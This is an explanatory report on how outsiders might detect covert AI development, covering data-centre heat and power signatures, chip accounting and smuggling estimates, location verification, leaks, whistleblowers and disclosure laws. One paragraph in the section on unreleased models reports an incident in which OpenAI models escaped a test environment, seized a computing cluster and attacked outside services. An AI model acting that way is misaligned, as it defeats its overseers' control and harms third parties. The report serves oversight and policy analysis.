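A site with 10,000 H100e stands out because it produces a lot of heat for its size, about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual. By contrast, a cluster of 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container with the same type of air conditioning that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings use.

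The paper concludes that observers can find most unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100e or more, and that detection becomes much harder below that. It acknowledges that this threshold rests on Clymer's analysis alone and that intelligence agencies may do better. Amazon's buildings without visible fans suggest that open-source researchers may sometimes do worse, even with sites well above 10 megawatts.

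Whether missing the smaller sites matters depends on what observers are trying to prevent. OpenAI had about 170 times as much computing capacity as a 10,000-H100e site at the end of 2025, so such a site could not match a frontier developer's whole operation. But one draft treaty listed in the paper would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a limit too low to enforce with satellites. If chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100e would pass it in about a day and a half, 1,000 in about two weeks and 100 in about five months.

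### When someone is hiding the site

Deliberate concealment makes every row of the table less reliable. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that observers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, but this is a judgement rather than a measured result. The paper lists concealment among the subjects it has not investigated enough.

An underground data centre has no visible roof for analysts to measure. It still needs electricity and must release heat, but observers may not know where to look for either. Sensors can detect vibrations from buried fans and compressors only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country.

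Comparing a building's size with its heat is less informative at mixed-use sites. Ten megawatts of cooling is unusual for a small shed but ordinary for a large factory or hospital campus. An innocent owner might also put AI chips in an industrial building because it already has a large power connection.

Spreading the work over many sites reduces the heat and power at each one but gives observers more sites to find. If each of ten sites has an independent 20 per cent chance of discovery, observers have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. They might still mistake it for a small, unimportant data centre, because a single site gives no sign of the other nine. Webster also points out that chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, so delays between distant sites waste computing time.

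### Beijing Military City as a test

Webster cites the delays as a reason to expect a covert Chinese project to be on one huge campus, and suggests Beijing Military City as the place. Observers have seen little there. Asia Times, citing the Financial Times, describes satellite images that show construction and deep holes on a 1,500-acre site about 30 kilometres from the capital. According to The Tribune, signs at the site forbid drones and photography, guards declined to comment, and nobody had observed a military presence.

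The rest is inference. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, saw "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways", but said he needed more information. Officials believe the holes are for bunkers to protect China's leaders in a war. A former American intelligence official reasoned from the site's scale that it could replace the wartime command centre in the Western Hills. Webster then suggests that a command centre could hide an AI data centre.

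Each step goes further beyond what the photographs show, and none of the observations favours AI over a command centre. The size of the site doesn't either, because at the density of the 10,000-H100e building, a million H100e would fit into about 50 acres, a thirtieth of the area. The nearby lake adds little evidence, since China has many lakes and an observer could make Webster's argument about any large guarded site beside one.

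Power and heat would distinguish between the explanations much better. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would use about 100 megawatts day and night. A command centre also needs computers and air conditioning, but has no obvious reason to use that much power. Observers could list in advance what such a load would require, including a grid connection or power plant of the right size and a way to release the heat. If the site were cooled with five cubic metres of lake water a second, the water would return about five degrees Celsius warmer, and observers could use thermal satellites to look for a warm patch on the lake in winter.

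A survey would be far more informative after the site opens than during construction. While builders are still digging, the site will be cold under either explanation, just as the unfinished tunnels at Kumchang-ri would have been empty whatever North Korea planned to put in them. If a survey after opening found a frozen lake and a grid connection sized for a command centre, Webster's theory would become much less likely, at least for a project as large as he has in mind.

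If observers found 100 megawatts of heat instead, it would be hard to believe that the site was only a command centre. But China's armed forces might also want a large data centre to store satellite images, break codes or run simulations. A warm lake would be as consistent with any of these uses as with Webster's theory, which is about artificial general intelligence.

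## Tracing AI chips that are unaccounted for

Observers who don't know which building to examine can start from the chips instead. They estimate how many AI chips the industry has produced, subtract those they can trace to an owner, and treat the remainder as an upper bound on what anyone could be hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* does this with Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025:

| | H100e |
|---|---|
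| Produced and sold worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million |
| **Remainder** | **4.5 million** |
| Part of the remainder that went to Chinese customers | 1.12 million |
| Part that went to other owners | 3.36 million |

According to the paper, researchers could probably trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million. This last step is a judgement and isn't based on further subtraction. A hidden developer who held the whole million would have about 60 per cent of OpenAI's computing capacity at the time, so a very large project would be possible even if the bound is right.

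### Untraced chips and hidden chips

Epoch AI traces chips mostly through financial data, rather than by following each one to a building. It divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips, then allocates them among buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one spends. From these figures, Epoch attributes about 21 per cent of that revenue in 2025 to Microsoft and about 13 per cent to Meta. It then raises the big buyers' chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent because they probably pay lower prices.

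A chip can stay untraced for ordinary reasons. Tesla told investors it had 120,000 H100e for training AI in September 2025, but Epoch AI's charts put Tesla under "Other" because it is a small owner. Dozens of young cloud companies probably own most of the other untraced Nvidia chips, and Epoch also lists national laboratories and businesses that buy their own machines. Epoch assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to "China" without naming a company, so chips at the Horinger campus count as untraced even though Huawei describes the site in its documents.

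A traced chip can also serve a covert project. Epoch credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, whoever is using them. If a ministry rented 50,000 H100e from a large American provider through a front company, the remainder would not change. The bound therefore applies only to projects that use chips not held by the known owners.

### Small errors in large totals

The remainder is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small percentage error in either can be as large as the remainder itself. If the traced total is correct but the industry sold 5 per cent more than Epoch estimates, another million H100e would be unaccounted for. If it sold 5 per cent less, the final remainder of a million would disappear.

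Some errors cancel out when the traced total is subtracted from the sales total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's TPU chips amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100e. The width of that range exceeds the final remainder, but Epoch assigns every TPU to Google, so an error in the TPU count would change both totals by the same amount.

An error in the estimate of how Nvidia's chips are divided among its customers carries through to the remainder. If Nvidia has sold 13 million H100e, roughly what Epoch's figures imply, an error of eight percentage points in the large customers' share would move about a million H100e into or out of the remainder. An error of that size is possible because Nvidia's "about 50 per cent" seems to cover four companies in some quarters and five in others, and Epoch had to work out which.

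The delay between a chip's sale and its use also complicates tracing. Epoch AI counts a chip when its supplier records the sale, but the first buyer is often a server manufacturer, and the finished server may then wait for a building to house it. Assuming a three-month delay, Epoch estimates that only 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. That is almost as many as the 4.5 million without a named owner, though many of the idle chips belonged to known companies.

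These errors will grow with production. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the world's stock doubles, a 5 per cent error will grow from 1 million H100e to 2 million.

### Estimating what smugglers moved

Some untraced chips went to buyers who were trying to avoid detection. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

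The estimate starts from indictments and news investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100e went missing or were diverted. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that figure. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China, though they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found servers containing about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites.

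The figure of 50,000 missing chips is what remains after subtracting the chips that are accounted for, so it does not show where the missing ones went. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, so some chips may have been waiting for installation. Epoch's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

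To account for smuggling that nobody has noticed, Epoch divides by an assumed detection rate:

total smuggled = amount in detected cases / share of smuggling detected

Epoch estimates that between 10 and 80 per cent of chip smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 per cent. No one has measured this rate, so Epoch drew partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), reasoning that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler also learn about his earlier shipments.

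Suppose 130,000 H100e in the detected cases reached China. The total would then be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.3 million at 10 per cent, and about 160,000 at 80 per cent. Most of the width of Epoch's range therefore comes from uncertainty about cases that left no evidence. In an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the problem to an iceberg.

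Epoch also estimated the total from the buyers' side. Reporters had found 70 to 100 dealers offering restricted chips in China, so Epoch multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for how much each sold. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the detected cases.

Averaging the two estimates produced a narrower range than either had alone, which is reasonable only if their errors are largely independent. Some of the same chips may appear in both. The dealer model also follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that same work to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100e. The broad agreement among the three organisations is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

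Dealers in smuggled chips described orders of 200 or 300 at a time, and one $120 million order was for a manufacturer of electrical appliances. If most smuggled chips go to buyers like these, they are too dispersed to train a frontier model. But if a state gathered 15 per cent of Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips at one site, it would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s there.

### What trade and purchase records can prove

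*Covert Compute*, published in September 2026, looks for smuggled chips in documents. Its publisher, C4ADS (2026), is an American non-profit group that investigates illicit networks. It used three types of record:

| Record | Finding | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese procurement records, July 2025 to January 2026 | Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million | A named institution arranged to buy a named product | When the chip entered China and what it now does |
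| Trade records, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | Someone declared restricted chips on that route | Whether the declaration was accurate and who the final user was |
| Company ownership records | Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has owners who may have ties to China | Who owns the importer on paper | Whether it diverted anything |

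Procurement records give the most detail about buyers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a contract under which a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100 chips from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Nvidia could legally sell A100s to China until October 2022, so the contract alone cannot show that anyone smuggled these four. Another document is a tender in which Shanghai Maritime University sought two restricted chips and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. The university had not yet awarded the tender, so it proves only that the university wanted to buy the hardware.

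Trade records can show that goods left a country soon after similar ones arrived. In an earlier investigation with the *New York Times*, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that contained restricted chips, and then sent on similar hardware. An investigator would need serial numbers or a witness to prove that the machines were the same.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. This is surely right, since 56 chips are less than a ten-thousandth of Epoch's median estimate. But the true volume can't be estimated from the documents without also estimating how often a smuggled chip appears in a public record.

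Chinese buyers have disclosed more about the chips they seek than one might expect. Costello (2026), writing for WireScreen, a company that sells corporate data, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Many of the notices named Nvidia products, and official military procurement channels had published them. The absence of such notices is therefore slight evidence against a large military purchase, but a covert project would presumably not publish them, and units that publish them now can stop at any time.

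### Checking where a chip is

Regulators could avoid much of this detective work if they could check each chip's location after its sale. The proposed Chip Security Act would require American AI chips to support such checks. The most promising method is *ping-based location verification*, in which a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the distance has a limit:

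maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided no other device can answer in its place. A slow reply is ambiguous because network congestion also causes delays.

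CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judged the available tracking methods on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether regulators could verify the results. Only pinging and physical inspections met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. CSET recommends using pings to generate leads and inspectors to follow them up, and making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after resale.

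The report concludes that the cost would be feasible but "non-trivial", and that the method's supporters have neglected its serious limitations. Feldgoise expects the method to make smuggling more expensive but says nobody can know how much smuggling it would prevent. A chip that never replies could be in a smuggler's warehouse, or it could be broken, switched off or still in its box.

A chip's location also does not show who uses it or for what, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. A developer working secretly in a country where its chips are supposed to be would pass every location check. An American tracking system would not cover Huawei's chips.

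### The dispute over DeepSeek's hardware

People also reason in the other direction, from a company's results to the chips it must own. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best American systems. Its technical report said that training had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip designed to comply with the export rules of the time. The report put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

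When DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 the following month, many commentators treated $5.6 million as the company's entire budget. Others thought it must have far more hardware than it admitted. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the export rules barred it from buying. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips of that generation, but said they were a mix that included types Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

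Outsiders could check whether the claimed training run was plausible, because DeepSeek had published the model. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter (the adjustable numbers a model uses at each step) and each token, or fragment of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek said it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

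Spread over 2.8 million chip-hours, this computation averages about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is ordinary, so the run did not require hidden chips.

In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, DeepSeek's paper on R1 in *Nature* reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost an additional $294,000 and used 512 H800s. DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work. These disclosures supported its account of the training runs but did not show how many chips it owned in total.

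Much of the argument compared how many chips DeepSeek owned with how many it used to train V3. Both figures could be correct, since a company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them. The quality of V3 was also weak evidence of a hidden stockpile, since good engineering could produce the same result with fewer chips.

### From chips to capability

Outsiders have also overestimated how much compute American developers use for training. In March 2025, Anthropic corrected a commentator who thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been trained with 10^26 operations (Willison, 2025). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. He says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took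 fewer than 10^26 operations each, and he credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

These statements weaken the inference that a developer with strong results has many chips, and weaken even more the inference that a developer with few chips cannot have a dangerous model. If chips run at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100e completes 10^26 operations in about two weeks, and a cluster of 10,000 takes about five months.

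Ten thousand H100e are about 0.05% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, far less than the error in any estimate of that stock. Chip accounting could therefore rule out a hidden fleet as large as OpenAI's, but not a cluster this small. Progress in algorithms would make the problem worse. If the operations needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 10,000 H100e five months would, two years later, need only about 1,100 for the same five months, too few for satellites to find reliably.

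In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) sees this as very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One proposal would let developers publish their algorithms because it assumes inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a frontier model, some unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train one.

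Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had referred to "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Developers also run many experiments to find better algorithms before the final training run, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A covert project that had to find these algorithms itself would need far more computing power than the final run uses, but one that stole or copied them might not. The same number of missing chips is therefore more worrying if a leading laboratory's methods have leaked.

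Counting operations more precisely would not fully solve the problem, because some kinds of training improve a model much more than others for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-4o's initial training, yet produced a far larger gain per operation. An observer who knew only the total computing used to train o1 would therefore underestimate its capabilities.

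The number of chips still limits how widely a developer can use a finished model. A cluster of 10,000 H100e could train a capable system in secret, but it could run far fewer copies at once than OpenAI's fleet. This limit matters a great deal if the danger comes from millions of copies doing research together, and much less if it comes from a few copies helping someone build a weapon.

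## Silence, leaks and disclosures from people and firms

Counting chips can put an upper limit on estimates of a covert project's size, but only the people who work on it know what the chips are computing and how good the results are. Those people leave traces when they stop publishing, change jobs, talk to friends and reporters, or occasionally go to the authorities. Most of these things also happen at lawful AI companies, which routinely keep secrets from their competitors.

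### Papers that stop and people who drop from view

Georgy Flyorov could learn something from missing fission papers because physicists normally published their results, but AI companies often don't publish theirs. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying some generative AI papers by six months to protect its lead. An observer who saw papers on a promising method stop appearing might suspect a secret programme when the company was only trying to stay ahead of its competitors.

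The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, gives some idea of how common this ordinary silence is. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, developers averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the questions had also changed. Companies disclosed least about training data and training compute, among other subjects. Lawful developers already say so little about their computing power that covert ones can hardly say much less, so silence on that subject has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

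A sudden change in one group's habits is more informative, but nobody seems to have counted how often lawful AI researchers stop publishing for six months or a year. Someone could easily count this from public lists of papers. Until then, any figure for how often lawful researchers go silent, including the invented 30 per cent used earlier for the walled industrial site, is a guess.

Staff departures are hard to interpret from outside. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing employees in Britain not to work for a competitor for up to a year. To an outsider, someone on those terms looks much like a recruit to a secret project or the founder of a start-up that hasn't launched yet. Job advertisements are ambiguous too, since a company that wants engineers with security clearances may have won a government contract.

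Waiting helps separate some of these explanations. If six specialists in the same narrow field leave different employers in one spring, the observer can check on them 18 months later. By then any paid leave will have ended, and most start-ups will have hired people, raised money or failed. If all six still have no visible employer, their absence would be much harder to explain, but a covert project might have finished its first large training run in that time.

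### Models that the public cannot use

Every frontier developer has unreleased models, if only because it has to build a model before anyone can test it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explain that before release they test their models' ability to break cryptography, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A company may also delay releasing a model because it is expensive to run or because the company wants to use it first.

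Developers sometimes give the public a weaker version of a model than they give selected testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI disclosed this difference itself, which a covert developer would not do.

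An accident also exposed unreleased OpenAI models in July 2026, when several copies escaped an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IFP, an American think tank that recounts the incident, worries that automated research could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to everyone else. The company with the stronger model might then gain a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion before outsiders knew the model existed.

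Companies let some outsiders see more than the public does, but they control what those outsiders see. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes how METR had to design questions with an obvious connection to that risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than English, and all four companies said they did not use such designs. It could not ask them to describe their training in detail, so it had little chance of finding a problem it had not already thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared.

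An unreleased model is almost no evidence of wrongdoing, because lawful and unlawful developers all have one. Investigators can learn more from whether the developer has told anyone outside the company what its strongest model can do, and whether that person was free to choose the questions.

### What outsiders could have inferred about the hidden cryptographic discoveries

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had used unreleased models to find the weaknesses "in recent months", and the companies had promptly told the US government. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates. Until that week, the companies had concealed a capability from the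 public and from foreign governments, with good reason, since publishing it could have helped attackers.

Outsiders already had evidence that such a discovery was possible. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK result was easy to check, because the attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone can run the code. In November, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I’ve been drinking wine in my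 kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) and was already wondering what else might follow.

A search for missing papers would have failed here, because both companies were publishing famous mathematical results while they kept quiet about this one. An observer counting their papers that autumn would have found more than usual.

From October onwards, people speculated online that AI companies were hiding a way to break RSA, an encryption method widely used in online banking and shopping. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that the companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Two days later, in *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that he had specific information about one breakthrough, which would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard many rumours of worse discoveries, but had no details. He took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about the companies' mathematics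 had often proved true, and because he thought it would be astonishing luck if all current cryptography survived AI systems so good at mathematics. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) he admitted that he could not trace the source of the rumours.

Other people were less careful. Elon Musk said he had heard "from a few people" that an AI company might have cracked RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA. The German cybersecurity agency then announced that its experts were reviewing the claim. The headline of *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) presented this announcement as a warning that RSA might have been cracked. An agency will look into an alarming rumour whether or not it is true, so the review was hardly evidence for the claim.

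On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. The main paper's title had already leaked by accident. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, had posted a *hash* of it, a string of characters computed from the title that would let him prove later that he had known it. Another user then had AI models generate plausible titles until one produced the same hash.

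The main result was an attack that only a quantum computer could run. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company quoted in *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), estimated that the attack would need at least billions of reliable quantum bits, while existing machines had thousands. A day later, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that the papers posed no immediate danger. Many people concluded that the rumours had been about these papers.

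They were right about the tip Aaronson had received, but not about everything else. On 2 December American security agencies revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. These weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged three days later, were unrelated to the lattice papers. The papers were a reason to think a second hidden discovery slightly less likely, because they explained some of the talk. They did not weaken Aaronson's other argument, that models this good at mathematics would probably find something.

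Even after the agencies' announcement, outsiders could not work out which systems were affected. The National Security Agency (NSA) had published a list of encryption methods for operators to look for in their networks. One cryptographer inferred from it that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common group of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The security firm Bitsight read the list as only an inventory. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the discoveries do not break RSA-2048. If so, the companies were hiding something other than what was rumoured.

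America 2.0's web page *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) rated the evidence as "low" on 29 November, with a rule that only a published method, a statement from a laboratory or a demonstration would raise the rating. This was a sensible way to avoid a false alarm about RSA. But the rating would have stayed at "low" even if a company had made a real discovery and kept it secret, so readers should not have treated it as the probability that such a discovery existed.

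Before 2 December, a careful outsider could have thought it quite likely that the companies had unpublished cryptographic results of some kind, but had little reason to believe any particular story about them. Some of the rumours came true. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) notes that many others were unfounded, and that much of the early talk seems to have come from misreading Aaronson. Nobody has counted how many rumours about AI companies turn out to be false, which an observer would need to know before trusting the next one. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) blames the lack of official detail for the increasingly dire speculation. A foreign government trying to judge American capabilities that week would have faced the same speculation.

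### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers can explain what a project is for, as Vladimir Pasechnik did for the Soviet biological weapons programme, but doing so may end their careers. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes an anonymous survey in which some staff at AI companies did not know where to report a concern, and others expected retaliation. One respondent expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Another thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best.

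Contracts have also kept people quiet. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn*, an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from discussing risks with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. OpenAI has dropped the non-disparagement agreements that staff had felt pressured to sign to keep their shares. Such contracts were part of the reason for the earlier lack of complaints, which made that silence weaker evidence that all was well.

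A large public protest is easier to notice than a private tip but may contain less information. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They claimed their companies were close to fully automating AI research, but IFP found that the letter gave no specific support for this claim. The number of signatures is good evidence that the worry was widespread inside the companies, but an investigator can't learn from it what to look for at any particular company.

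Scher suggests attracting more tips by paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Both incentives would probably produce more reports, including false ones. Curveball, an Iraqi engineer, made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories, seemingly to get asylum. The SEC reduces this problem by paying only after investigators have confirmed a report. Asylum is harder to delay, since a genuine informant's family may be in danger as soon as he talks.

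Another of Scher's proposals would make lying harder for a company already known to inspectors. Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that nobody was doing forbidden research. A company that wanted to cheat would have to deceive all of them or persuade all of them to lie. Deceiving them may not be difficult in a large organisation. Wilson and colleagues report that whistleblowers at Boeing each saw separate hazards and did not know about one another, so none could describe the whole problem.

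### What firms have to report

The United States has no federal law written to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Wilson and colleagues explained the gap in June 2025, and in August 2026 IFP was still asking Congress to fill it. Existing federal laws protect people who report fraud against investors or other financial misconduct. They would not help an employee who reported a dangerous model at a company that had never promised the model would be safe. Most states forbid firing someone for a disclosure in the public interest, but courts have required the employee to name a specific law that the employer broke.

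California has gone further. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The main duties are:

- **Publication.** Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers publish a report when they release a new frontier model.
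- **Internal models.** Large developers regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.
- **Incidents.** Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger.

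California's law leaves much undisclosed. The state may withhold the summaries and incident reports from the public. The special protection for whistleblowers does not cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model's discovery of a mathematical weakness in encryption does not count as an incident. The threshold is also high enough that, if California counts operations as Kaplan does, its rules for frontier models would not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026.

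The European Union has a lower threshold. Its AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act, including employees, contractors and job applicants.

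But the Act mainly covers products. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that kept its strongest model for its own researchers might therefore have to give the Commission very little information about it, and a defence ministry would not have to give any.

Both sets of rules rely on the developer to count its own operations and recognise its own incidents. They are most useful when a company will obey the law but would rather not volunteer information. If a company is hiding a project, the rules mainly add a second offence and give a disgruntled employee something specific to report. Observers can still learn from the disclosures by comparing them with other documents. For example, a company's public plan might describe safeguards for a type of model that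 it has never mentioned elsewhere.

### Procurement notices, military papers and copied models

States also leave records when they buy equipment and employ scientists. Analysts have used Chinese procurement notices to see which restricted chips universities and military units were seeking. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy at Georgetown University's CSET, examined 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, to work out what kinds of system the armed forces wanted. An ordinary modernisation programme would produce hundreds of such notices.

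Research papers can reveal more than purchases. In November 2024, Reuters found a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the country's Academy of Military Science. They had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model to gather intelligence and support military decisions. Satellite imagery would not have revealed this work, because adapting a small model takes few chips. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing heavily in AI. The paper was good evidence of military interest, but the researchers were not hiding work they had published, and armed forces in many countries experiment with language models.

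Scher points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. This would catch people who break the rules openly, perhaps because they object to them. A covert project would more likely show up as a gap in publications, but such gaps are common, for the same reasons that companies go quiet.

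Another kind of trace appears on a competitor's servers when a developer uses *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The developer can send a commercial model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which costs far less than discovering how to produce such answers itself. According to The Next Web (September 2026), three American security agencies on 8 September accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

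Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Reuters (November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. IFP had recommended in August that the US government help companies counter distillation.

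The accusation and the responses are largely compatible, because the Chinese officials defended the practice and the dispute is mostly about how much it contributed. Outsiders will find that hard to settle. The company that answered the questions can see which accounts sent them, but a large batch of questions might also come from a business processing documents or from researchers testing the model. A new model that sounds like Claude or ChatGPT is also weak evidence, because the web is now full of text that those systems wrote. Even proof that a company distilled an American model would not show how much that improved its own model.

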